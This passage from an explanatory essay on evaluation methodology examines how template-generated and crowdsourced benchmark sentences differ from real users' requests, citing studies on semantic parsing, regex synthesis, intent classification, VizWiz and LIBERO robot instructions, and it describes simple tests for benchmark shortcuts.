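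The pattern ratio falls as the number of sentences grows, because a generator runs out of new patterns. It also ignores the words, so "tap the cancel button" and "open the garage door" count as the same pattern. The aim is to match users, who repeat themselves, so a higher ratio is not always better. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) reports 1,248 patterns for questions from DataMorgana, a tool designed for variety, against 573 for questions from a plain prompt. The human-written questions in the comparison were more concentrated than DataMorgana's, with 9.9% of them beginning with the same pattern as "What is the difference between". Volunteers wrote those questions for a dataset, so they too are an imperfect guide to users.

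*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, January 2026) applies measures like these to the commands in datasets for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Two of these datasets, RT-1 and TacoPlay, have template-like commands. For comparison, the study includes ALFRED, a set of written household instructions, and SCOUT, in which people talk freely to a robot they are guiding around. The overlap in the last column is the average similarity of two randomly chosen commands, based on the longest sequence of words they share.

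| Dataset | Different commands | Different words | Compression ratio | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-1 | 577 | 49 | 118.2 | 0.19 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 74 | 158.9 | 0.30 |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 2,627 | 5.9 | 0.21 |
| SCOUT | 8,795 | 1,631 | 4.9 | 0.07 |

RT-1 has more than 3.7 million sentences but a vocabulary of only 49 words. In the last two columns, it is 20 times as repetitive as ALFRED by compression but slightly less repetitive by overlap. This is probably because RT-1 pairs the same command with thousands of recordings of a robot carrying it out. These repeats inflate the compression ratio but have little to do with the range of sentences. A tester who cares about that range should remove exact duplicates first.

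These sets aren't paired by meaning either. RT-1's robot handles kitchen objects while SCOUT's robot drives around, so part of the difference in vocabulary comes from the tasks. The difference in overlap between SCOUT and the template-like sets is still good evidence that people vary their sentences more when they talk freely.

Wanna and colleagues also counted negations and found them in fewer than 1% of commands. They regard this as a gap, since a robot should understand "the apple that is not rotten". Negation was rare in the human dialogue too, though, so its rarity in a template-based set doesn't show that the set is unnatural. A feature's share means little until the tester has the users' share to put next to it. (The counting itself needs checking. Standard part-of-speech taggers had recurring trouble with robot commands, so the team used a language model and reviewed a sample by hand.)

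All of these measures count the words people said, so they miss what people left out. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) examines instructions that leave part of the task, or how to carry it out, implicit. Such omissions can be found only by comparing an utterance with its intended meaning, which is another reason to pair utterances by meaning.

### What each mismatch costs a parser

Herzig and Berant used their formula to measure both mismatches for two collections of natural questions, GeoQuery on geography and Scholar on academic publications. For each subject, they also followed Wang and colleagues' method, starting with the meanings and having crowd workers reword canonical utterances.

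| Feature of the question | GeoQuery, natural | GeoQuery, generated | Scholar, natural | Scholar, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation ("state with no rivers") | 1% | 55% | 1% | 57% |
| Largest or latest ("the longest river") | 27% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| Counting ("number of papers") | 10% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| One condition ("parsing papers") | 81% | 20% | 50% | 22% |
| Two conditions ("2019 parsing papers") | 19% | 80% | 42% | 78% |

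The generator produces far too many negations, probably because it lists everything the grammar allows. Wherever the grammar allows a condition, it also allows its negation, which people rarely need. Some generated requests make no practical sense, such as one for the sum of the publication years of all papers on semantic parsing. In a random sample of 100 generated GeoQuery examples, Herzig and Berant judged 31 unlikely to come from a user.

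Despite this excess, the generator misses many questions that people ask. Its output depends on a depth limit, which caps how many layers of rules can build on one another. The next table shows how many examples it produces at each limit and what share of the natural questions have a logical form that matches a generated one once names are blanked out.

| Depth limit | GeoQuery examples | GeoQuery questions covered | Scholar examples | Scholar questions covered |
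| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 166 | 51.7% | 91 | 17.4% |
| 5 | 4,480 | 76.5% | 2,283 | 63.7% |
| 6 | 249,617 | 89.4% | 91,739 | 90.9% |
| 7 | 2,086,830 | 94.1% | 655,516 | 95.2% |

Workers have to reword every example, at six cents each in this study. For GeoQuery, this costs about $270 at depth 5 and about $15,000 at depth 6. Depth 5 is therefore the practical choice, but it leaves out almost a quarter of GeoQuery's questions and more than a third of Scholar's.

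Those omissions matter a great deal to a parser. Herzig and Berant trained one on the reworded depth-5 examples and tried it on the natural questions, counting an answer as correct if the parser's logical form returned the right result. On GeoQuery it got 78.7% of the covered questions right and 10.7% of the uncovered ones. On Scholar the figures were 65.6% and 5.2%. Weighting these by coverage, as in the formula for overall accuracy, gives about 63% for GeoQuery and 44% for Scholar. If the parser had done as well on uncovered questions as on covered ones, it would have gained 16 points on GeoQuery and 22 on Scholar. (That is probably too generous, since the uncovered questions tend to need more layers of rules and may be harder anyway.)

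To isolate the effect of wording, Herzig and Berant had to hold the meanings fixed. They took the logical forms of the natural questions, generated the canonical utterance for each, and had 12 graduate students in language processing reword them. They told the students to depart clearly from the canonical wording, and corrected the typos afterward. The resulting questions had the same meanings as the natural ones, and were reworded as well as one could reasonably hope. Herzig and Berant then trained a parser on these questions and tested it on natural ones.

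| Training questions | GeoQuery accuracy | Scholar accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural questions | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Natural meanings, reworded by students | 77.7% | 73.5% |
| Generated meanings, reworded by crowd workers | 61.9% | 40.8% |

The change of wording alone lowers the score by 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on Scholar. Switching to generated meanings lowers it by another 15.8 and 32.7 points. That step also replaces students with crowd workers, so the meanings may not account for the whole second drop, but they look like a bigger problem than the wording on both subjects.

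How many points a parser loses because of wording depends on how much information about language it starts with. The parsers in the table used ELMo, which represents each word according to its context. With GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same representation in every context, the loss rose to 13.3 points on GeoQuery and 11.0 on Scholar. Current language models contain far more information about language than ELMo did, so they may well lose less than 9 points.

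This experiment measures how much training on unnaturally worded questions hurts a parser. All the test questions were natural, so the 9-point drop does not measure how much a rule-generated benchmark inflates scores. The result is only indirectly relevant to test scores, in that it shows that reworded and natural questions differ in ways that affect a parser.

Herzig and Berant also found that every parser got more than 80% right on held-out questions of the same kind as its training questions. The Scholar parser in the last row would therefore have scored over 80% on a benchmark made like its generated training set, but its accuracy on natural questions was 40.8%. They also used the held-out questions to decide when to stop training, which may have raised these scores slightly, but not nearly enough to explain a 40-point gap.

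### Three ways of describing a text pattern

Another comparison with real requests comes from regular expressions (regexes), formal patterns that a computer uses to find or check text, such as "one or two digits, then a full stop". Programmers often ask for help with them on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. *Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares 62 of these posts with two datasets. For the older one, NL-Turk, a program generated regexes with stiff descriptions, which crowd workers then reworded. The team built the other, StructuredRegex, by modelling its regexes on those in the posts and drawing each one as a diagram with only a few words on it, so that workers had little text to copy.

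| | NL-Turk | StructuredRegex | Stack Overflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions | 10,000 | 3,520 | 62 |
| Average length in words | 12 | 33 | 25 |
| Different words | 557 | 873 | 301 |
| Average depth of the regex | 2.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Stack Overflow's words covered | 34.4% | 55.9% | |
| Stack Overflow's regexes covered | 23.5% | 84.3% | |

In the row of different words, StructuredRegex and NL-Turk can be compared directly because each dataset has close to 120,000 words in total. StructuredRegex has over 50% more different words than NL-Turk. The real posts have the fewest, but their count isn't comparable because they contain only about 1,550 words in total.

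Ye and colleagues also read 150 descriptions and noted their features. In StructuredRegex, 70% had more than one sentence, compared with none in NL-Turk. Also in StructuredRegex, 29.7% of descriptions used expressions that refer back to something, such as "it", compared with 5.1% in NL-Turk, and 20.6% were ambiguous, compared with 2.3%. The team gave no such figures for Stack Overflow, so these results show that StructuredRegex's descriptions are richer than NL-Turk's, but not that they are closer to what programmers write. StructuredRegex exceeds the real posts in length and depth.

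The coverage figures and a test on 51 of the posts are better evidence of closeness to users' language. A model trained on NL-Turk solved none of the 51, and its lists of candidates never included the right regex. The best model trained on StructuredRegex solved seven, or 13.7%. With so few posts, the true rate could be from about 7% to 26%.

StructuredRegex changed both the regexes and the way descriptions were collected, so the improvement could come from either. Separating the two effects, as Herzig and Berant did, would have required workers to describe the regexes from the posts. NL-Turk contains regexes of the same form as those in about 12 of the 51 posts, but the model trained on it failed on all of these. Missing regexes can't explain those failures, so the wording is a likely cause.

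## What crowdsourced utterances can and cannot stand in for

To judge how natural a generated sentence is, researchers usually compare it with what crowd workers write, partly because they have few alternatives. Companies rarely release their logs, which contain customers' private data and have commercial value. Experts could write the sentences, but *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) warns that experts tend to favour the phenomena their own field studies. Crowd workers are cheaper and have no such speciality.

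Crowd workers word their requests differently from users because the workers have just read somebody else's description of the request and don't need what they are asking for.

### Words that workers pick up from the task

What people have just read influences the words they choose, an effect called *priming*. It explains why the worker in the California example kept "traverses" and "the largest length". In another of Herzig and Berant's examples, the program's sentence asked for a paper "whose keyphrase is deep learning and that has the largest publication year". The worker changed "largest" to "most recent" but still asked for "the paper with a deep learning keyphrase", a phrase that comes from the database. The nine points lost with Herzig and Berant's graduate students show that telling people to avoid the original wording is not enough.

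Descriptions of a situation can prime people too. The workers who wrote MultiWOZ, a large collection of dialogues about booking hotels and restaurants, followed scripts. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, by Harm de Vries, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Christopher Manning, quotes a script in which the restaurant "should serve chinese food and should be in the south". The worker wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would probably say "Chinese restaurant". Another script contained the garbled phrase "should be in the type of hotel", and the worker copied it almost exactly. Because a program generated these scripts, anyone who used MultiWOZ to judge how natural a template sounds would partly be comparing one program's phrasing with another's.

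### Patterns that spread from the instructions

Workers who write freely still see a few examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared those examples with the items workers wrote for 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering. In DROP, which tests numerical reasoning about a passage of text, seven of the ten examples and 62.5% of the workers' questions had an opening such as "How many yards" or "How many touchdowns". Across the 14 benchmarks, the most common pattern in the instructions covered about 73% of the examples and 60% of the collected items. Parmar and colleagues call this repetition of patterns from the instructions *instruction bias*.

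The overlap could arise even without the examples, since a question about the length of an event naturally starts with "how long". To check, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without the original examples. When the task was to ask how long events last, 68% of questions written with examples used "how long", compared with 38% of those written without. When the task was to write questions that require working out what a word refers to, 32% used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. The examples clearly had an effect, but more than half of the "how long" questions would probably have appeared anyway. These percentages are rough because only ten participants wrote five questions per task.

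The effect of a common question pattern on scores depends on the training data. When Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on DROP questions with the common pattern, it scored 75.7 out of 100 on that kind of question and 31.8 on the rest, with partial credit for answers that shared words with the right one. After training on all the questions, the model scored 76.0 on questions with the pattern and 78.9 on the rest, so the pattern no longer helped it.

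The smaller models with full training scored an average of four points higher on questions with the pattern across seven benchmarks. If 60% of a benchmark's questions have the pattern and users never use it, a four-point difference inflates the overall score by 0.60 × 4 = 2.4 points. This error is small compared with those that missing types of request can cause. But it could be larger for real users, whose questions may differ from both kinds of benchmark question. Parmar and colleagues could not measure that because they knew of no collection of complex questions that people had asked naturally.

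### Crowd workers and drivers

To measure how much crowdsourced utterances differ from those of users, researchers need both for the same requests. In *Towards an Automatic Assessment of Crowdsourced Data for NLU*, Braunger, Maier and colleagues collected both kinds in German for seven in-car tasks, such as calling a contact or finding a petrol station. For each task, 1,080 crowd workers read a description and recorded a voice command. Another 45 people made their requests while steering through a driving simulation. They thought they were talking to the car's software, but the researchers were simulating its responses, a setup known as a *Wizard of Oz* experiment.

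| | Crowd workers | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary (type–token ratio, adjusted for size) | 34.9% | 35.3% |
| Words essential to the task | 38% | 30% |
| Imperatives ("Call Barack Obama") | 62% | 46% |
| Statements ("I would like to call Barack Obama") | 5% | 27% |
| No verb | 11% | 5% |
| Marked as polite | 13.7% | 60.9% |
| With filler words such as "uh" | 4.4% | 9.0% |

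The crowd workers' vocabulary is as varied as the drivers', so a tester who only counted distinct words would see no difference. In the other rows, the crowd workers' utterances are more like a command generator's output than the drivers' are. They are brief, use imperatives, and seldom include "please". If a benchmark full of imperatives were compared with these utterances, it would look more natural than it is.

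Crowdsourced text doesn't always differ from users' language in the same direction. On the car-sales site that Ventirozos and colleagues studied, annotators who thought up their own searches wrote about twice as many words as real visitors. People type fewer words into a search box than they speak to a car, and the length of what paid writers produce seems to fall between the two. So no fixed correction will turn crowdsourced text into users' language.

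The comparison has some weaknesses. The drivers saw pictures of their tasks, while the crowd workers read text, so some of the difference may come from priming. The count of polite utterances includes those that start with "I", so "I would like to call Barack Obama" counts in two rows of the table. The drivers, like the crowd workers, were also not real users, since they were doing assigned tasks rather than acting on their own needs.

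Despite these differences, the crowdsourced utterances worked well as training data. Braunger and colleagues trained two commercial-grade language services, Microsoft's LUIS and the open-source Rasa, either on the crowd's utterances or on 60% of the drivers'. They tested both versions on the rest of the drivers' utterances, and the average scores were very similar. However, the crowd supplied several thousand training utterances and the drivers only 189, so quantity may have made up for differences in style. It is also easy to tell seven very different tasks apart, since a word like "degrees" identifies a request to change the temperature, however politely the driver phrases it.

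Only the training data varied, as in Herzig and Berant's experiment, so the result doesn't show that a crowdsourced test set would have given an accurate score.

### What live systems receive

Wording can matter more in harder tasks. *Data Collection for a Production Dialogue System* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a banking assistant that had to sort requests into 47 *intents*, or kinds of request. Some were nearly alike, such as asking when one spent money at Starbucks and asking how much. The 3,988 test sentences were a mixture of real customers' queries and cases that developers had written.

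The team compared two ways of prompting crowd workers. Some workers read a scenario, such as "You want to ask about the balance of your bank account." Others got a sentence to reword, such as "What is the balance of my bank account?" With equal amounts of training data, the better of two classifiers was 75.5% accurate when trained on the responses to scenarios and 76.4% accurate when trained on the rewordings. But the scenario and the sentence share almost all their important words, so they may have primed both groups about equally. The similar scores therefore don't show that priming is harmless.

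Changing the source of the sentences made a much bigger difference. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 84.7% when workers reworded four sentences per intent drawn from the test collection instead of four invented by engineers. Kang and colleagues took the prompts from one half of the collection and tested on the other. Workers can learn from real queries both how customers talk and which details they ask about, so the eight-point gain probably reflects both language and meaning. Part of it may also come from the developers' cases, which appear in both halves. Variety mattered as well, since accuracy with only one sampled sentence per intent was 71.7%, lower than with four invented ones.

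*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) tested systems only on messages from live chatbots. The test set contained the first message each user sent over 15 days to a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and an online gaming company. Experts in each business wrote the training sentences after studying earlier queries. On messages that matched one of the chatbot's intents, the best systems got 73.5%, 84.0% and 66.5% right. Similar systems had scored above 90% on crowdsourced sets.

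That gap can't show exactly how much crowdsourcing inflates a system's score, because the datasets also differ in other ways. The chatbots had only 328 to 600 training sentences for 21 to 59 intents, far fewer sentences than the crowdsourced sets had. The messages were also hard to label. Annotators agreed on 73% to 80% of them, and experts settled the rest. For example, one customer wrote "20 % discount available on emi", where EMI means paying in monthly instalments. The answer key labels this as a question about offers. All four commercial platforms labelled it as a question about instalments, which is arguably also a correct reading.

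HINT3 is better evidence about the kinds of message that artificial test sets leave out. Of its 2,371 test messages, 60% matched none of the intents. Some of these mixed languages, and Arora and colleagues automatically counted them as out of scope. Others were sensible questions that the business had not anticipated, such as "Covid19 how can you deliver". No worker following a task description from 2019 would have written that, and all four platforms treated it as a question about whether the shop delivers to a certain postcode.

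Logs are also biased. Bowman and Dahl point out that users' questions depend on what they think the product can do. Someone whose assistant has failed at long requests will learn to make short ones. Logs are therefore a better guide to what people say to the present system than to what they would say to a more capable one.

### The argument from ecological validity

De Vries and colleagues borrow the standard of ecological validity, or closeness to real use, from psychology. For research on systems that people control with language, they propose a procedure in four steps:

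1. Find people who would do some task better with a language interface than with the alternatives.
2. Record them doing that task with a simulated system, in a Wizard of Oz experiment.
3. Train a model on the recordings.
4. Let the same kind of people use the model, and find out how satisfied they are.

They then list five ways in which benchmarks depart from this procedure.

| Departure | Example | What goes wrong |
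| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic language | BabyAI's generated commands | The wording is much simpler than people's |
| Artificial task | A game of finding a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions | Nobody needs a system that does this |
| No prospective users | Spider's database questions, written by 11 computer science students | Some questions are close to literal translations of database code |
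| Scripts and priming | MultiWOZ's booking dialogues | Workers copy the script, and a search never takes more than two attempts |
| Single turns | Questions from search-engine logs | Users cannot follow up on an answer |

Synthetic language is the only fault specific to rule-generated benchmarks. Crowdsourced benchmarks can have all the others, so replacing templates with crowd workers may improve the sentences without making the test much closer to real use. Even genuine search queries lose context when they stand alone. In one small collection of conversations about a database, 36% of the questions depended on earlier parts of the conversation.

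The VQA (visual question answering) dataset holds more than 750,000 questions about pictures, and its makers mentioned helping visually impaired people as a use. But they collected the questions by asking sighted crowd workers to "stump this smart robot". *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead used questions from a phone app that had served blind people since 2011. Users took a photo, asked a question aloud and received an answer from a person. After removing anything that might identify someone, the team had 31,173 questions.

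The most common question was "What is this?" Others began with "Hi" or "Okay", or lost their first words because the recording started late, as in "oven set to thanks?" About 28% of questions began with a rare first word, twice the share in a later version of VQA. The average length, 6.7 words, was similar to that in artificial datasets. The biggest difference was that 28.6% of the questions had no answer, often because the photo was blurred or missed the object. The sighted workers could see the picture before they asked, so they were unlikely to ask questions that had no answer.

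Three models trained on VQA scored about 14% on VizWiz. With training on VizWiz, they reached about 47%, against 75% for people. Gurari and colleagues' breakdown by type of answer suggests that most of this gain came from learning to say that a question has no answer, rather than from adapting to more natural questions. For one of the models, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 7% to 78%. These make up 34.6% of the questions when sorted by answer, so they contributed about 25 points (0.346 × 71) of a 33-point gain. On yes-or-no questions, the same model improved only from 60% to 68%. Vocabulary also contributed to the low initial scores, since the models could choose only among 3,000 answers and few of those were common in VizWiz. Conversational phrasing may have played a role, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of poor photos.

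The case strongly supports the argument about prospective users but provides little support for the narrower argument about wording, because a template-based test with blurred photos and an "unanswerable" option would have exposed most of the weakness.

Models have improved a lot since then, but studies with blind users still find problems that a single-turn benchmark of photo descriptions would miss. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, to use for two weeks. The app's first descriptions of their photos averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of cases, and 22.2% of the app's answers to these were wrong and another 10.8% were refusals.

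The participants rated their satisfaction at 4.1 out of 5, but some of the errors, such as a wrong medication dose, were ones a blind person can't easily notice. Satisfied users may therefore have received wrong answers, which is a problem for the fourth step of de Vries and colleagues' procedure, so someone also has to check the answers.

Correct answers can also be unhelpful. In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Pull the door handle", which is accurate but doesn't tell a blind person where the handle is. They tested twelve open models, without extra training, on videos and questions from blind users, and the best got 54% right. These were small models, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest systems would perform.

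### When an artificial test is enough

Many builders of rule-generated benchmarks would reply that they never claimed to measure usefulness. Lake and Baroni's test measures whether networks can recombine familiar words, so it doesn't matter that people don't give robots commands like "jump around right". Bowman and Dahl add that natural text mixes the skill being tested with knowledge about the world, and that this knowledge can easily dominate the score.

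De Vries and colleagues accept much of this. They call artificial tasks an interesting playground for new ideas about learning and modelling, but they object to a stream of papers that each slightly raise the score on such a task, since nobody knows whether small gains carry over to real applications. That distinction seems fair, because we can learn something about a network from its total failure on a simple command, while an improvement from 97% to 98% may reflect only the benchmark.

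The utterances in the comparison set should therefore come from the people, situation and kind of system that the claim is about.

| Claim | Suitable utterances |
| --- | --- |
| The model can combine known words in new ways | Generated sentences with a controlled split between training and test |
| The model understands a request in many wordings | Crowdsourced utterances for fixed meanings, preferably prompted with pictures |
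| The assistant understands its present users | A random sample of recent logs, including requests it cannot fulfil |
| A planned assistant will understand its users | Utterances from prospective users of a prototype, in the place where they would use it |
| The assistant helps its users | Whole conversations on tasks the users chose, with independently checked answers |

A developer who can't get a sample of what customers ask can still report a narrower but useful result, such as "The assistant understood 90% of crowd workers' rewordings of our 47 requests." Claiming that it understood 90% of what customers ask would require that sample.

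## Testing whether a simple strategy can pass the benchmark

Comparing the wording can show that a benchmark's sentences differ from users' sentences, but not whether a system can use the difference to score well. A tester can check this by writing a program that clearly doesn't understand language and seeing how it scores. If it does well, the benchmark has a *shortcut*, a simple strategy that scores highly without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The following tests look for shortcuts, starting with the easiest to run.

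| Test | Cost | What the result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match keywords | A few lines of code | A high score means that names in the commands give away the answers |
| Reverse the templates | Hours or days of programming | A high score means that a list of rules can replace understanding |
| Shuffle the words | Another run of the system | An unchanged score means that the system didn't need the word order |
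| Blank or replace the instruction | Another run for each replacement | An unchanged score means that something else gives away the task |
| Hold whole templates out of training | Training the system again | A large drop means that the system depended on familiar patterns |

### Matching keywords

Suppose a screen has five buttons, named Cancel, Close, Login, Save and Search. The keyword program taps the first button whose name appears in the command. If no name appears, it taps a button at random. The table shows what the program does with five commands from the toy generator and five invented requests for the same buttons.

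| Generated command | Program taps | A person's wording | Program taps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tap the cancel button | Cancel | "stop this order" | a random button |
| click save | Save | "save it" | Save |
| press the login button | Login | "sign in please" | a random button |
| select the search button | Search | "where do I search" | Search |
| tap the close button | Close | "get rid of this, and don't save" | Save (wrong) |

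The program gets all five generated commands right, so a perfect score on them can't distinguish a good system from this program. The program gets two of the person's five requests right and one wrong, and it has a one-in-five chance on each of the other two, so its expected score is 2.4 out of 5, or 48%. Random tapping would score 20% on either set, so keywords help with natural requests too, but much less.

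The keyword program also helps a tester interpret the scores of real systems. If the program solves 90% of a benchmark and a real system solves 92%, the real system may have solved only a fifth of the items that need more than keywords. Its accuracy on those items is worth reporting separately.

### Reversing the templates

A parser can reverse the toy generator's templates by deleting the verb at the start, cutting off any location phrase at the end, deleting "the", "button" and "with name", and looking up what remains in the list of button names. As long as every button has a different name, this handles all 24 sentence shapes and therefore all 24,000 items, but it fails on "stop this order".

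A benchmark's builders have its grammar, so they can almost always write a simple parser that passes it. A grammar-based parser solves SCAN, for instance, and bAbI's short, regular sentences suit the same approach. The test is more informative if someone who has seen only the training examples writes the parser. If that person can do it in an afternoon, a neural network can probably learn the same rules.

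In benchmarks with pictures, a parser solves only part of the problem. It can turn a CLEVR question into its logical form, but the system must also recognise the objects in the picture to answer it. A high CLEVR score is therefore better evidence of visual recognition and reasoning than of understanding questions.

### A five-word window on grammar

A tester can also train a deliberately weak model and see how well it scores. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) did this with BLiMP, a popular test of whether language models know English grammar, and Zorro, a similar test with a smaller vocabulary for models that learn from speech to children. A program generated BLiMP's sentence pairs from templates, 1,000 for each of 67 kinds. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical sentence,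 and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Their weak model was a *5-gram model*, which predicts each word from the four before it. They trained one version on the words in transcripts of conversations with children and another on the parts of speech. They compared both with BabyBERTa, a small neural language model trained on the same text. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 kinds of sentence pair and on about a third of BLiMP's 67.

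The templates explain much of this. In BLiMP's pairs about words like "himself", only one noun comes before the pronoun, so a model can't pick the wrong one. In four of BLiMP's six kinds of subject-verb agreement pair, the subject and verb are next to each other. In the other two, another noun separates them, and a 5-gram model with far more training text scored well below chance, while neural models did better. The neural models must have learned something that doesn't fit in a five-word window. But the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so they may have learned only to make the verb agree with it.

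Counting wins slightly favors the 5-gram models, because they get two attempts at each kind of pair. On Zorro, BabyBERTa averaged 78.9%, compared with 63.4% for the 5-gram model trained on words and 57.6% for the one trained on parts of speech (guessing would give 50%). The experiment is better evidence about the tests than about BabyBERTa. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues consider about half of BLiMP's kinds of pair uninformative, since a model can pass them without knowing how sentences are structured.

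### Corrupting the instructions in LIBERO

The most thorough tests with corrupted instructions come from robotics. LIBERO is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects, and it has become the standard test for vision-language-action models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote its instructions by condensing people's descriptions of everyday activities in Ego4D, a large video collection, into templates such as "Open ..." and filling these with objects from the simulator. LIBERO is therefore rule-generated, although its templates derive from human language.

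The benchmark has 130 tasks in four suites.

| Suite | Tasks | What changes from task to task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 10 | Where the bowl is that the robot must put on a plate |
| Object | 10 | Which object the robot must pick up, and which other objects surround it |
| Goal | 10 | Only what the robot must do, with the same objects in the same places |
| LIBERO-100 | 100 | Objects, places and actions |

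Researchers usually test only ten of the last 100 tasks, a set of longer tasks called Long. They report success on Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and often the average of the four.

In the Object suite, a robot that recognises the arrangement of objects can identify its task without reading the instruction. It may also have memorised the right movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks, with identical instructions and barely visible changes in the objects' positions. When they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

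That striking example is a single task from the Object suite, and the paper gives no success rate for it. The paper's best-known result, a fall from over 90% to 0.0%, came from moving the objects or changing the task, so it is not evidence about nonsense instructions.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test. With a blank instruction, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it did with the original instruction. When they changed the target to another object in the same scene, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero because the robot kept going for the original object.

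*LIBERO-Plus* concluded that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely", which is too strong. In the same study, rewording the instructions cut the success of ten models by 25 points on average, which could not happen if the models ignored them. The abstract of the conference version (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits the claim.

### "Do something"

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced every instruction with "do something". It tested two models, π<sub>0</sub> and its successor π<sub>0.5</sub>, with and without a new method meant to make robots' actions depend more on language. The method trains the model on many rewordings of each instruction. While the robot is running, the method also calculates what the model would do without an instruction and amplifies the difference the instruction makes. The table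 gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed the task.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π<sub>0</sub> | Original | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | Words shuffled | 83.0 | 97.4 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | "Do something" | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Original | 95.4 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 89.6 |
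| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Words shuffled | 96.4 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | "Do something" | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |
| π<sub>0</sub> with the new method | "Do something" | 86.6 | 93.4 | 9.4 | 70.2 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> with the new method | "Do something" | 88.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 84.4 |

When the instruction is "do something", the models complete almost none of the tasks in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share the same scene. A robot that always performed the same task would score 10%, which is close to the scores of three of the four versions. In the other suites, the unmodified models still complete 29% to 73% of the tasks.

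The new method raises these figures substantially in every suite except Goal. "Do something" does not specify which object to pick up, so a score of 100% on the Object suite shows that the model can infer the task from the scene. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless count the increases as greater robustness to damaged instructions. They also warn that their model may hesitate when the instruction is that vague, but in their results, π<sub>0.5</sub> with the new method completed 70.6% of the tasks when told to "do something", compared with 46.9% for the unmodified model.

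Shuffling the words made little difference in most cases, even in the Goal suite, where the robot needs the instruction. Presumably the words are enough to tell the ten tasks apart even without their order. Liu and colleagues trained a robot on the Long tasks with labels such as "Task 5" in place of instructions. Its success rate, averaged over training, was 50%, compared with 48% for a robot trained with real sentences, though both robots were much weaker than current ones. For a fixed list of tasks, an instruction can work as a label, so a good score doesn't show that the robot understands the sentence.

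### When the scene and the instruction disagree

A drop in the score is harder to interpret than an unchanged score, because the model may have needed the information in the instruction or may only have been disrupted by the strange text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave two models gibberish and blank instructions. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97% to 100% of the tasks, but π<sub>0.5</sub> completed only 62% to 72%. OpenVLA-OFT's score shows that the scene contains enough information to complete the tasks, so the unfamiliar instructions probably disrupted π<sub>0.5</sub>.

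In the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT managed only 10% to 13%, because it fell back on one default task, such as turning on the stove. (Fei and colleagues wrote that blank instructions badly hurt this model only on the Long tasks, though Xie and Alanwar read the same results as a heavy loss on Goal.)

A better way to see what a model relies on is to leave the scene unchanged and give the robot an instruction for a different task that is possible there. Xie and Alanwar tested two models this way, OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub>. In the Goal suite, both models followed the instruction 97% of the time. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the scene's usual task in at least 97% of attempts, even though the instruction named another object in plain view. π<sub>0.5</sub> followed the instruction in 28% of attempts, did the usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%.

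OpenVLA-OFT can therefore follow LIBERO's instructions, but it doesn't when the layout already identifies the task. This makes the average over the four suites a poor measure of language understanding. A robot that ignored the instructions would still average 77.5% if it recognised every task in Spatial, Object and Long from the scene and completed it, and scored 10% on Goal by always doing the same thing.

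### Holding templates out of training

Researchers usually divide a dataset by assigning items at random to training and test sets. With a rule-generated benchmark, this puts nearly every template in both sets, as with the toy generator's 24 sentence shapes. To test a system on unfamiliar patterns, a tester has to keep all items from some templates out of training.

In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for systems that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. "What states border Texas?" and "What states border Massachusetts?" need the same query with a different name in it. The usual *question split* can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Their *query split* keeps all questions that need the same query, apart from names, in the same set.

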